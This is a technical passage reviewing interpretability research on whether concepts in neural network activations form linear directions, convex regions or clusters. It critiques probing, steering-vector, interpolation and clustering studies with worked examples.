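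If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the log-odds contain the term −½*h*ᵀ(*Σ*₁⁻¹ − *Σ*₀⁻¹)*h*. In the one-coordinate case, reducing the standard deviation of the positives to 0.5 changes the log-odds to −1.5*x*² + 16*x* − 31.3. The log-odds are now above zero only when *x* is between 2.58 and 8.09, so the region classified as positive is bounded. In higher dimensions, the region is bounded if the positives are narrower than the negatives in every direction. If they are narrower in some directions and wider in others, the region is unbounded.

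Even here, the far edge is an extrapolation. The point 8.09 is about eight standard deviations from the centre of either class, so no natural example would reach it. The evidence for the quadratic term comes from examples near the two clusters, and it applies to the far edge only if the Gaussian assumption holds that far out.

### Comparing linear and curved probes

To test for the quadratic term, a researcher can fit a linear probe and a more flexible one to the same data, then check whether the flexible probe has a higher log-likelihood on held-out questions.

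A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates would need about 8.4 million quadratic terms, far more than the data could support. A practical version first reduces each activation to about 20 coordinates, for example its position along the linear probe and along the 19 directions in which the rest of the activation varies most. With 20 coordinates, the probe has 210 quadratic terms. The researcher chooses the coordinates and penalties using the fitting data alone, and estimates the uncertainty of the difference by resampling whole questions.

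A test that discards coordinates would miss any curvature in them, so a kernel probe is a useful second check. The probe scores an activation by its similarity to the examples it was fitted on, and its boundary can take almost any shape. Since similarity usually depends on distance, the scaling of the coordinates affects the result.

In the original two-dimensional example, neither accuracy nor likelihood can reveal the disc. The linear probe already classifies every example correctly, so a quadratic probe cannot improve accuracy. It cannot meaningfully improve the likelihood either, because scaling up the weights of a linear probe that separates the classes brings its likelihood arbitrarily close to the maximum.

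A small change to the example makes the two scores differ. Suppose 200 reviews lie at (0, 0), all of them negative. Another 100 lie at (3, 0), and 95 of those are positive. Finally, 50 lie at (3, 2) and 50 at (3, −2), with 30 positive at each point. The odds that a review is positive now fall with distance from (3, 0), even among reviews with the same first coordinate.

| Probe | Probability at (3, 0) | Probability at (3, ±2) | Accuracy | Log-likelihood per review |
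|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.775 | 0.775 | 88.75% | −0.267 |
| Quadratic | 0.95 | 0.60 | 88.75% | −0.218 |

By symmetry, the linear probe gives no weight to the second coordinate, so it assigns the same probability to all 200 reviews on the right. The quadratic probe can give the two groups different probabilities. Reviews in both groups are more likely to be positive than not, so both probes classify all 200 as positive and make the same 45 errors. Their accuracy is therefore identical, and only the difference in likelihood shows that the second coordinate matters.

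A concept can still be a direction even if another probe outperforms the linear one. The definition allows the concept's strength to level off or jump, in which case the log-odds would not be a straight-line function of *v*·*h*. A fair comparison therefore includes a third probe, which takes one weighted sum of the coordinates and applies any non-decreasing function to it.

| Simplest probe that matches the best held-out likelihood | What the natural data could be |
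|---|---|
| Linear | a direction, or clusters with the same covariance |
| Never-decreasing function of one weighted sum | a direction whose strength levels off or jumps |
| Quadratic, with odds falling in every coordinate away from a centre | one region, at least in the coordinates tested |
| Kernel only | several clusters, or a curved shape |

Comparing a linear probe with a quadratic one still only measures how natural activations are distributed. The quadratic probe may outperform the linear one because the positive examples happen to be less varied, even if later layers read the concept from a single weighted sum.

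### Concept activation regions

An early version of the kernel comparison came from research on image classifiers and similar networks. The established method fitted a linear classifier to examples with and without a concept and used the classifier's weights as the concept's direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, objected that a network can learn to separate classes without making every concept linearly separable. In their example, a network distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

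They replaced the linear classifier with a kernel classifier and called the part of the space where it answers yes the concept activation region. They tested both classifiers on three kinds of data:

- handwritten digits, with 4 concepts such as whether the digit contains a loop
- recordings of heartbeats, with 4 concepts defined by cardiologists
- photographs of birds, with 112 concepts such as the colour of the wings

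For each concept, they fitted both classifiers to 200 positive and 200 negative examples and measured their accuracy on 100 held-out examples. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers.

Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the widening gap to Cover's result, since the deeper layers of these networks have fewer dimensions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cover counted labellings of the points used for fitting, and these accuracies were measured on held-out points. It seems at least as likely that deeper layers group examples by class, so that a concept shared by several classes ends up in several places.

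The researchers also tested how well each method identifies which classes have which concepts. For regions, they measured the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. The correlation between this share and the share that human annotators had marked as having the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For the linear method's score, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But that score measures how often a small step along the concept vector makes the class more likely, so the two methods differ in more than the shape of the boundary.

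These results are good evidence that some concepts in these networks do not occupy one side of a flat boundary. They do not show that the concepts are bounded, because a kernel classifier also does well on a concept made up of several unbounded pieces. Not every concept needed a curved boundary. In a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, a linear version of the same researchers' classifier detected the five standard grades of the disease with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy.

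### Separation as a predictor of steering

Separation may predict whether steering will work, even if it cannot identify a direction. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this on six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the slope of a line fitted to the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. Their main measure of separation was the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance within the two classes.

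Across all pairs of dataset and layer, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Pooled over the models, it was 0.74 whether average differences between datasets or between layers were removed. A more elaborate measure, manifold capacity, correlated less strongly with steerability, at 0.47 to 0.76. It is based on how few dimensions a random projection can keep while the convex hulls of the two classes remain separable.

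Part of the correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai steered with the difference-of-means vector at its original length, so a longer vector moves the activation further at the same strength. It also raises the ratio, whose numerator is the vector's squared length. On the personality datasets, they checked the numerator and denominator separately, and the full ratio was the better predictor in five of the six models.

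Both hypotheses also predict a high correlation. If the concept is a direction, well-separated classes give a good estimate of that direction. If it is a region, a high ratio means the negatives are tightly packed compared with their distance to the positives, so one shift carries most of them into the region. In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is 9 divided by 1.83, or about 4.9, whether the later layers respond to the disc or to the first coordinate alone. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 lowers the ratio to 0.06, although a linear probe still makes no errors.

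The weaker results for manifold capacity don't favour a direction either, because manifold capacity is another summary of the same two sets of natural activations and contains no information about what happens beyond them.

To explain the correlation, Bhattarai and Alhanai ran 6,000 simulations in which they built activations from a known concept direction plus other overlapping features. The difference of means recovered the true direction more accurately when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Its accuracy was only weakly related to the number of other active features, at −0.33.

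The simulation assumes a true direction, so it cannot test whether there is one. The same relationship would appear if the concept were a region. With *n* independent examples in each class and a true ratio of *S*, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true difference of means is roughly 1/√(1 + 1/(*nS*)) in high dimensions, whatever the shape of the classes. For 400 examples per class, that is about 0.82 when *S* is 0.005 and 0.98 when *S* is 0.05. The ratio predicts how accurately the two means can be estimated from the data.

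### Overlap along the steering line

Braun measured separation mainly along the difference-of-means line, which is the line that steering follows. The index *d*′ is the distance between the two class means on that line, divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. Across the 36 behaviours, those with a higher *d*′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Steering backfired on about a third of all prompts, with rates for individual behaviours ranging from 3 to 50 per cent.

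Braun computed *d*′ on the same activations that determined the line, which inflates *d*′. If activations were pure noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, two random groups of 500 would have a *d*′ of about 4. The inflation should be much smaller for matched pairs and for real activations, which vary mostly in fewer directions. It also affects all 36 behaviours similarly, so it matters more for the size of *d*′ than for how the behaviours rank.

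Braun concludes from the link between overlap and unreliable steering that the less steerable behaviours are not well approximated by a single direction. The overlap alone doesn't support this, because classes can overlap heavily along the difference-of-means line used for steering even when the log-odds are exactly linear. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, which makes the log-odds linear. Each coordinate has variance 1, the correlation between the coordinates is 0.9, and the difference of means is (1, 0). Along the difference-of-means line, *d*′ is 1 and the best threshold classifies 69 per cent of examples correctly. Along *w*, which is proportional to (1, −0.9), *d*′ is 2.3 and accuracy rises to 87 per cent.

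A low *d*′ can therefore mean that the concept is not a direction, or that it is a direction but the activations vary a lot along the steering line for other reasons. Fitting *w* and measuring *d*′ along it on held-out data would help distinguish these cases. Braun partly did this by also computing *d*′ along the directions of the two fitted classifiers, but on the same data used to fit them.

### Information that steering cannot use

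A probe can also easily detect a concept at a layer where steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that a logistic regression probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B for all five of the main task types, but adding the difference-of-means vector at early layers had no effect. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

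Billa's explanation for the probe's success, that some separating boundary almost always exists in the activations' 2,304 dimensions, can't account for the accuracies because they are cross-validated. Unequal class sizes might explain them. The sequence task had 10 prompts with the target answer "November" and 423 with other answers. If those were the two groups the probe had to distinguish, always predicting "not November" would have been 97.7 per cent accurate.

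Billa instead used the logit lens to predict the effect of steering. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. Lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score. Across 24 two-way concepts, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia, the rank correlation between a concept's highest lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

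Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among the 9 to 14 concepts per model with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

For the five main task types, Billa also placed a small neural network between the activation and the final step and measured what the network could recover. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered 88 per cent of the answers to arithmetic prompts, while the lens recovered none. For geography, the network's best result was 100 per cent and the lens's was 28 per cent. Billa interprets gaps like these as a sign that the concept is present in a non-linear form.

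That reading goes too far, because the lens is one fixed linear map and a different linear map could also close the gap. In Billa's own results, accuracy on geography at layer 22 rose from 26 to 70 per cent with a tuned lens, which first passes the activation through a fitted affine map. Much of what the plain lens missed there was therefore linearly readable. Measuring non-linearity would require comparing the small network with a fitted linear map on the same held-out prompts.

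Billa's correlation does bear on the readout, because it connects steering to the scores the model itself computes. It suggests that near the output, a steering vector works when it points towards the target token's own weights, as we would expect if the concept were a direction. It doesn't show how the model reads concepts in the middle layers, or whether the effect would persist if steering went far beyond the natural examples.

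## Testing convexity by interpolating between examples

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. To test a concept for convexity, a researcher can take two activations that have the concept and check whether the points on the segment between them also have it. Tětková and colleagues developed two versions of this test, one based on straight segments and one based on chains of neighbouring examples.

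The idea comes from cognitive science, where Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people's natural concepts form convex regions in a space where similar things are close together. Convexity would make a category easier to learn from a few examples, because anything between two known members would also belong to it. It would also arise if people put each thing in the category with the nearest prototype. The points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a region that lies entirely on one side of each of its flat boundaries is convex.

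### The two procedures

The Euclidean score for a class at a given layer takes four steps:

1. Collect the activations of all inputs that the model assigns to the class.
2. Draw random pairs of these activations and place 10 evenly spaced points on the segment between each pair.
3. Feed each point through the remaining layers and record which class the model predicts.
4. Score each pair by the share of its 10 points that keep the class, then average over the pairs.

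The graph score never creates a new activation:

1. Take the activations of inputs from all classes and link each one to its 10 nearest neighbours.
2. Draw random pairs from the same predicted class and find the shortest path between them along the links.
3. Score each pair by the share of points on the path, leaving out the two ends, that belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no connecting path scores 0.
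4. Average over the pairs.

The Euclidean score is evidence about how the later layers read out the concept, because they have to classify interpolated points that no input produced. The graph score is mainly evidence about how natural activations are distributed, because every point on a path is a natural activation, although the labels still come from the model.

Either score can be high for a class that is far from convex. Suppose a class fills two discs of radius 1, centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with equal numbers of examples in each. Half of all random pairs fall in the same disc and have a Euclidean score of 1. For the other half, usually only the points near the ends of the line lie inside a disc, about 2 of the 10, so the average over all pairs is about 0.6. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the pair scores as well as their mean.

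In a language model, later layers also use the activations at other token positions. If a researcher interpolates between two hostile film reviews at the last token only, those layers still have access to the original review's text, and the model may output "hostile" whatever the new activation contains. A safer test is to insert the interpolated activations into neutral prompts, after checking that inserting either endpoint makes the model answer "hostile".

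### Results in five domains

Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to five networks. These networks had not learned the classes during pretraining, so they fitted a linear layer on top of each network and used that layer's predictions as labels. They then fine-tuned each network on the classes and measured both scores again.

| Data | Network | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Variation in later recall explained |
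|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 7% |
| Wrist movements | a convolutional network | 4 | 25% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 18% |

All the scores were well above the random-label baseline, and they generally rose from layer to layer. For wrist movements, the Euclidean score rose from about 80 per cent in the first layer measured to 100 per cent in the last. But in the pretrained RoBERTa, the only language model of the five, the Euclidean score rose steeply in the second half of the network while the graph score stayed roughly constant.

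Fine-tuning generally raised both scores. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4 per cent before fine-tuning and 98.9 per cent after. But fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions, which were used as the labels. For spoken digits, their accuracy rose from 64 to 99.9 per cent, so the scores before and after fine-tuning describe different sets of recordings. Scoring both networks with the dataset's own labels would show how much of the increase in the graph score came from changes in the activations.

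Raw graph scores from different datasets are not comparable because the baseline depends on the number of classes. The supplement to the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025 rescales the score to (*c* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *c* is the raw score and *b* is 1 divided by the number of classes. This turns the 78.4 per cent for blood cells into 75.3 per cent. The rescaled score is 0 for random labels and 1 for a perfect result, but the scale still has no reference value for a class in two pieces.

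Using 3, 5 or 20 neighbours instead of 10 made little difference to the results for photographs. Linking all points within a fixed distance worked badly, because it left many points unconnected and pushed the scores towards zero. Skipping the unconnected pairs brought the scores close to those from nearest neighbours, so it helps to count pairs with no path separately from pairs whose path runs through another class.

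Tětková and colleagues also asked whether the convexity of a class's region before fine-tuning predicts how well the network later learns that class. They measured learning by recall, the share of a class's examples that the fine-tuned network classifies correctly. In the 2023 version, recall correlated with the graph score at 0.22 and with the Euclidean score at 0.24. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, Jensen (2025) describes the published result as showing that more convex regions lead to better learning.

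The effect looks modest. When Tětková and colleagues pooled all five domains, a straight line fitted to the graph scores explained 27 per cent of the variation in recall. Within individual domains, the figure was 1 to 18 per cent for four of them and 69 per cent for the fifth, which had only four classes. Pooling probably exaggerates the relationship, since the domains differ in both average recall and number of classes. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports a further correlation, between convexity in image models and agreement with human behaviour. Neither correlation shows whether a class is a direction or a region, because both shapes can be convex.

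### What passing and failing can decide

A half-space and a disc are both convex, so a perfect score is compatible with either hypothesis. In the original two-dimensional example, every segment between two positives stays inside the disc around (3, 0) and to the right of the probe's boundary. Extending the segments beyond the examples could distinguish the two hypotheses, but interpolation only tests points between examples.

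A clear failure of the Euclidean test is more informative than a pass. If a concept is a direction, the activations at which its strength exceeds a given threshold form a half-space, which is convex. A failure too large to be explained by noisy labels therefore rules out a direction, as well as a single convex region. The concept could still be a region of another shape, because a bounded set can be curved or consist of several separate pieces.

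| Shape of the class | Euclidean test | Graph test |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | pass | pass, if the data have no large gaps |
| Disc | pass | pass, if the data have no large gaps |
| Two separate discs | fail | fail |
| Thin half-ring | fail | pass |
| Convex region with examples only at its two ends | pass | may fail |

The last two rows show how a class can pass one test and fail the other. In a half-ring, neighbouring examples form a chain around the bend, so the shortest path stays in the class while a straight segment crosses the gap. In the last row, every point between the two groups would keep the label, but there are no natural examples there for a path to pass through. The shortest path may then detour through a dense neighbouring class, or there may be no path.

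Plotting each pair's Euclidean score against the distance between its endpoints helps distinguish a curved class from one in several pieces. Two compact, well-separated clusters give scores near 1 for close pairs and low scores for distant ones, with little in between. In a curved class, scores fall gradually as the endpoints move apart.

The Euclidean test is also useful on the examples without the concept. The complement of a half-space is itself a half-space, so if the concept is a direction, both the positives and the negatives should pass. The complement of a disc is not convex, because a segment between two negatives on opposite sides crosses the disc. If the positives pass and the negatives fail, the concept is not a direction, and a single convex region is a good candidate. This only works if the negatives lie on more than one side of the region. In the original example, they all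 lie on the line *x* = 0, so no segment between them comes near the disc, and they pass even if the concept is the disc.

In high dimensions, the midpoint between two activations is not a typical activation, which affects how to interpret the Euclidean test. Suppose activations vary independently in 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Natural activations then lie about 64 units from the mean, while the midpoint of a random pair lies about 45 units from it. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, which makes the gap less clear-cut, but midpoints still tend to be unusually close to the mean. Passing the test shows that the later layers give these midpoints the same label as the original examples, even if natural examples never occur there.

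### Why the last layer always passes

After the last hidden layer, a linear layer gives each class *k* a score *a*ₖ(*h*) = *w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Suppose class *k* has the highest score at two activations. For any other class *j*, the difference *a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ is then positive at both. It changes at a constant rate along the segment between them, so it stays positive, and *k* has the highest score along the whole segment.

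The Euclidean score at this layer is therefore 100 per cent for any weights, including random ones. If the classes are defined by dataset labels instead of the model's predictions, a misclassified example lies in another class's region, and segments from it can fail the test. The graph score is not guaranteed to be 100 per cent with either kind of label, and for blood cells it reached only 78.4 per cent. It was also below 100 per cent for wrist movements, where Tětková and colleagues suggest that the examples of a class form several disconnected groups inside its region.

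In Llama models, the guarantee also holds for the activation just before the final rescaling, which divides the activation by a measure of its length and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight. Dividing every token's score by the same positive number does not change which token scores highest, so the activations at which a given token is the most probable form a convex set.

The guarantee applies only to the set of activations that make one particular token the most likely. If a model expresses hostility by answering either "bad" or "awful", the activations that produce each word form a convex set, but the union of the two sets may not be convex. The guarantee also does not apply to a property of the whole output distribution, such as its variance.

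### Curved beliefs about a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a property of this second kind. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, keeping the standard deviation at 100. When they plotted the activations, those for successive means lay along a smooth curve.

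Linear probes showed little sign of this. The probes identified which of the nine means an activation came from with accuracy 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe fitted to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate as the researchers applied it further along the curve. A linear probe could read the mean over short stretches, but no single direction worked for the whole range.

They then tested a straight path at the last layer. They subtracted the average activation for mean 300 from the average for mean 700 and added about half the difference to activations for mean 300, aiming for an output with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. Outputs steered to a mean of 500 had a much larger variance than intended. When they instead moved along a curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. The activations that produce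 normal distributions with this standard deviation therefore do not seem to form a convex set.

The curve alone may not explain the extra variance. So close to the output, and leaving aside the final rescaling, the halfway activation gives each number *x* the average of its two original log-probabilities, up to a constant. If both original outputs were exactly normal, this average would be

−[(*x* − 300)² + (*x* − 700)²]/(4 × 100²) = −(*x* − 500)²/(2 × 100²) − 2,

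which describes a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, exactly as intended. The rescaling would, if anything, make it narrower. The halfway point between two activations of equal length is shorter than either, and scaling it back up exaggerates the differences between scores. The extra variance probably arises because the model's outputs are only approximately normal. If the model gives distant numbers more probability than a normal distribution would, averaging the log-probabilities produces a wider result.

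A model can also produce a wide output without steering, when the evidence in its prompt conflicts. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through. The model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its variance jumped and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the straight path leaves the set of activations for a standard deviation of 100, but this does not prove that it leaves the set of natural activations.

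### Straight paths between days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues ran their weekday experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and also tested months, letters and ages, with questions such as which letter comes four letters after M. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For each pair of answers, they placed 50 points on the straight line between their averages and 50 along the curve. They inserted each point into the model's activations on 16 randomly chosen prompts and averaged the resulting output probabilities.

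The jumps between non-neighbouring answers on straight paths occurred for all four concepts. Near the middle of some paths, the total probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer. To measure how far steering moved the outputs from the model's usual ones, the researchers fitted another curve to its outputs without steering. They then added up the distances from each steered output along the path to the nearest point on this curve. The distance between two distributions *p* and *q* was −log Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*), which is zero when they are identical.

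| Concept | Departure, straight path | Departure, curved path | Correlation with output distance, straight | Correlation with output distance, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, straight paths departed from natural outputs 2.8 times as much as curved ones. The two correlations in the table come from a comparison without steering. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of answers in activation space, both in a straight line and along the curve, and compared each measurement with the distance between the corresponding outputs. The distance along the curve correlated more strongly with the output distance for all four concepts, and by a wide margin for ages.

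They also searched for activations that would produce a path along the curve of natural outputs. The curve fitted to the activations explained 77 per cent of the variation in the recovered path for days and 47 per cent for ages, compared with 42 and 24 per cent for a straight line. This is better evidence about the readout than the steering comparison, because the search targeted outputs rather than the activation curve. However, the search covered only 32 dimensions of the subspace in which the researchers had fitted that curve.

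These results show that the activations for all the days taken together do not form a convex set. They do not test whether any single day's activations form one, because these paths run from one day to another. A convexity test for Monday needs both endpoints to be Monday activations.

Even the jumps are partly compatible with linear scoring, which can divide the circle of days into seven equal, convex wedges. On a path around the circle from Monday to Thursday, a third of the length lies in Tuesday's wedge and a third in Wednesday's. On the straight path, only 14 per cent lies in each, and the midpoint is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, where all seven days have similar scores. Probability would therefore seem to jump from Monday to Thursday even though every day's region is convex. The leading days' scores also fall towards the centre, so an unrelated token with a constant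 score could overtake them.

A rise in the probability of unrelated tokens also doesn't prove that the model has lost the broader concept of a weekday. The unrelated tokens could have a total probability of 0.3, more than any single day, while the seven days together have 0.7. To test the broader concept for convexity, a researcher would add up the probabilities of all seven days at each point and check whether the total drops between the endpoints.

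Wurgaft and colleagues caution that the answers in their tasks are values of the concept itself, such as a day or an age, and that concepts such as refusal and flattery remain untested. Days and ages also have a natural order, so their activations can lie along a curve. Hostility in a film review may come in degrees too, but it could take several unrelated forms, in which case its activations would probably form clusters.

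### Convex mixtures of archetypes

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and suggests that each transformer activation is a sum of several convex mixtures. A convex mixture is a weighted average of a few reference points, called archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For instance, the mixtures of three archetypes fill a triangle. On this account, a concept is a bounded convex region, so its examples should pass the Euclidean test if the readout follows the same boundaries.

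The argument for the proposal is based on attention, the step in which a transformer layer combines information from different tokens. Each attention head outputs a convex mixture of vectors from the tokens, which is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads. But the vectors being averaged change with every image, so a point halfway between activations from two images may not be a mixture of either image's vectors.

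The measurements of DINOv2's concept vectors offer only indirect support. Some of the vectors found with a sparse autoencoder cluster tightly, and others point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. How often two concepts occurred together correlated only weakly (0.28) with the similarity of their vectors. These findings are evidence against concepts being nearly perpendicular directions spread evenly through the space. They don't test convexity, because vectors with the same angles between them could describe either half-spaces or bounded regions.

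## Testing whether the examples form clusters

If a concept occupies several separate regions, its examples should form clusters in activation space. Finding clusters is only limited evidence for separate regions, because clustering methods often report clusters in data that have none, and because the examples of a concept that is a direction can also form clusters.

### Three ways to look for clusters

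K-means always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, so researchers usually check whether the clusters are stable. They fit k-means separately to two random halves of the questions, use each set of centres to assign the same held-out activations to clusters, and compare the two assignments with the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often the assignments agree on whether a pair of activations belongs together. It is 1 for identical assignments and about 0 for unrelated ones. K-means can settle on a poor solution, so researchers should repeat each fit from several random starting points.

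Unstable clusters are probably artefacts, but stable ones can be too. For example, k-means with two centres will split a single elongated cloud of activations across the middle every time.

Held-out likelihood helps to catch this. The researcher fits one Gaussian to the activations, then mixtures of two, three and more, and compares the average log-density each gives to held-out activations. Here are three large datasets with a single coordinate, all with mean 2 and variance 5:

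| Data | Two k-means centres | One Gaussian | Best mixture of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal clusters at 0 and 4, each with standard deviation 1 | −0.02 and 4.02 | −2.22 | −2.05 |
| One Gaussian cloud | 0.22 and 3.78 | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| Even spread from −1.87 to 5.87 | 0.06 and 3.94 | −2.22 | −2.05 |

K-means splits all three datasets at 2, and the split is stable each time. Comparing likelihoods gives the right answer for the single cloud, where a second Gaussian brings no benefit. But a mixture also has a higher likelihood than a single Gaussian on the even spread, which has no clusters, because several overlapping Gaussians fit a flat distribution better than one does. A higher likelihood for a mixture therefore shows only that the data are not a single Gaussian.

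The researcher also needs to find a gap between the clusters to claim that they are separate. Two equally common Gaussians with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the first dataset the centres are four standard deviations apart, and the density halfway between them is 27 per cent of the density at the peaks.

To measure neighbourhood agreement, the researcher uses the labels to find the 10 nearest activations from other questions for each example of the concept, and counts how many are also examples. Repeating the count with shuffled labels gives a baseline. High agreement shows that the examples lie near one another, but not that a gap separates them from the other activations. For instance, if points fill a square evenly and those in the right half are the examples, nearly every example has only other examples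 as neighbours, even though the concept is a direction with a threshold.

### An early neighbourhood test

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran an early neighbourhood test on BERT, a language model released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they collected one last-layer activation for each of 624,712 sentences from four datasets, then looked at the ten sentences that scored highest on a given neuron, meaning a single coordinate of the activation.

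Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates, and in novels they described people pulling out documents or walkie-talkies. This variation was typical, as neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists of a neuron's ten most activating sentences and in 82 per cent of the equivalent lists for random directions, compared with 14 per cent for random sets of sentences.

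Bolukbasi and colleagues explained this by distinguishing three kinds of concept. Global concepts become more common along some direction from any starting point. Local concepts form clusters but have no such direction. Dataset-level concepts have a direction, but they become more common along it only in the region where one dataset's activations lie. A linear classifier could separate most of the datasets, so the sentences that activated any given neuron most came from a different part of the space in each dataset.

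Their neighbourhood test used dot products to measure two sets of similarities, those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space, and those among the top sentences themselves. If the two sets match, the top sentences are about as close together as immediate neighbours. The overlap between the histograms of the two sets averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. This difference was statistically significant overall (*p* = 0.0004), but not at the 5 per cent level in two of the four datasets taken alone.

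Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a match is not enough to tell whether the closeness comes from a local concept or a global one. They argue that a global concept can't be responsible when a neuron's apparent meaning changes between datasets. That argument is incomplete, because a neuron might combine several global concepts, with a different one prominent in each dataset.

They also found evidence of global directions. They sorted the sentences by a neuron's value, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but if the datasets were independent, chance would produce this for fewer than one pair in ten million.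 BERT therefore has both clusters and global directions. The results are also a practical reason to draw positives and negatives from the same source, since clusters may otherwise reflect where the texts came from.

### A mixture of Gaussian regions

Testing one Gaussian against several is difficult in a large model, because the covariance matrix of a single Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Shafran and colleagues avoid this problem with a mixture of factor analysers, which assumes that each cluster varies mainly in a few directions. An activation from component *k* has the form

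*h* = *μ*ₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + *ε*.

The centroid *μ*ₖ is the centre of the component. The columns of *W*ₖ, called loadings, span its local subspace, and *z* gives the activation's position in that subspace. The noise *ε* is independent in each coordinate, and its covariance *Ψ* is the same for all components. Component *k* therefore has covariance *W*ₖ*W*ₖᵀ + *Ψ*. With 10 loadings in 4,096 dimensions, *W*ₖ has 40,960 entries. Rotating the loadings within their subspace leaves the covariance unchanged, so an individual loading may not have a definite meaning, although the subspace does.

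The responsibility of component *k* for an activation is the probability that the activation came from that component. Bayes' rule gives it as

*R*ₖ(*h*) = *π*ₖ*N*ₖ(*h*) / Σⱼ *π*ⱼ*N*ⱼ(*h*),

where *N*ₖ is the Gaussian density of component *k* and *π*ₖ is the share of activations it accounts for.

A component can have a high responsibility for an activation that lies outside the region. In the original two-dimensional example, suppose we fit one Gaussian to the line of negatives and another to the disc around (3, 0), with equal shares. The negatives have variances of 0.25 and 1.33, allowing for shared noise, and the disc has a variance of 0.25 in both coordinates. The steered point (3, 2) is outside the disc and four standard deviations from its centre. But it is even less likely under the other Gaussian, so the disc's component has a responsibility of more than 99.999 per cent. Shafran and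 colleagues similarly note that the mixture may assign an unusual activation to the nearest component even if none fits it well.

They trained 12 mixtures, covering two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components. Each component had 10 loadings. The training data was 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. They ran K-means on a sample of 4 million activations to get the starting centroids, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to raise the likelihood.

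The result depended on how the centroids were initialized. After training, the average distance between centroids was 108 when they started from k-means, 144 from randomly chosen activations, and 72 from random noise. Starting from k-means gave the best likelihood. Testing stability would still require comparing how different runs assign activations to components, because two runs could have similar average distances without having found the same components.

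### What the components contain

Some components were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for film genres. Gemma's components were more often narrow, while Llama's were mostly broad. Moving an activation towards the film centroid promoted words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance". Adding one loading promoted fantasy words, and adding another promoted words about television.

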